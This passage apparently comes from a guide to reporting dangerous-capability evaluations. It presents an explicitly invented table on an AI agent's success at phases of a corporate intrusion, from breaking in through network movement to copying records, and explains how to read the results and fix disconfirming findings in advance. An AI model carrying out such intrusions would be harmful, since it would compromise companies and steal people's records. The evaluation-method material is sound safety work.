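A short table can give readers most of what they need to check a judgement of risk. The example below uses the five invented scores from the start of this section, and its other details are invented too.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Phases tested | Studying the company 95%, breaking in 90%, finding a password 85%, moving through the network 50%, copying out records 90%; 20 independent tasks for each |
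| Starting access | Isolated tasks: whatever the earlier phases would have provided. Complete runs: the company's name and website |
| Guidance | The goal only |
| Budget | $100 and ten hours per attempt |
| Defences | Automatic protection on every machine; nobody responding to alerts |
| End-to-end results | The agent got the records in 4 of 20 runs; 11 of the 16 failures happened while it was moving through the network |
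| Untested phases | Tricking employees, keeping access for more than a day, extortion |
| Finding that would change the judgement | Any complete run that succeeds while a security team is responding, or success in more than half of the runs without one |

The agent finished 20% of the complete runs, while the product of its phase scores was 33%. With only 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the two figures are consistent. The failures and the phase scores both show that the agent is weakest in the same part of the intrusion.

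An evaluator could conclude from this table that the agent sometimes robs a company of this kind without help if nobody is watching the network. Someone who can already move through a network could use the agent for most of the remaining work. The tests provide no evidence about a company with an alert security team, or about attacks that begin with a phone call to an employee. A statement about risk would also need to cover who can use the model, which safeguards apply to them and how many companies are as poorly defended as this one.

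Evaluators should fill in the last row before they run the tests. Otherwise a developer that wants to release the model can dismiss each new success as unrealistic, and a critic can say the testers didn't try hard enough whenever the model fails.
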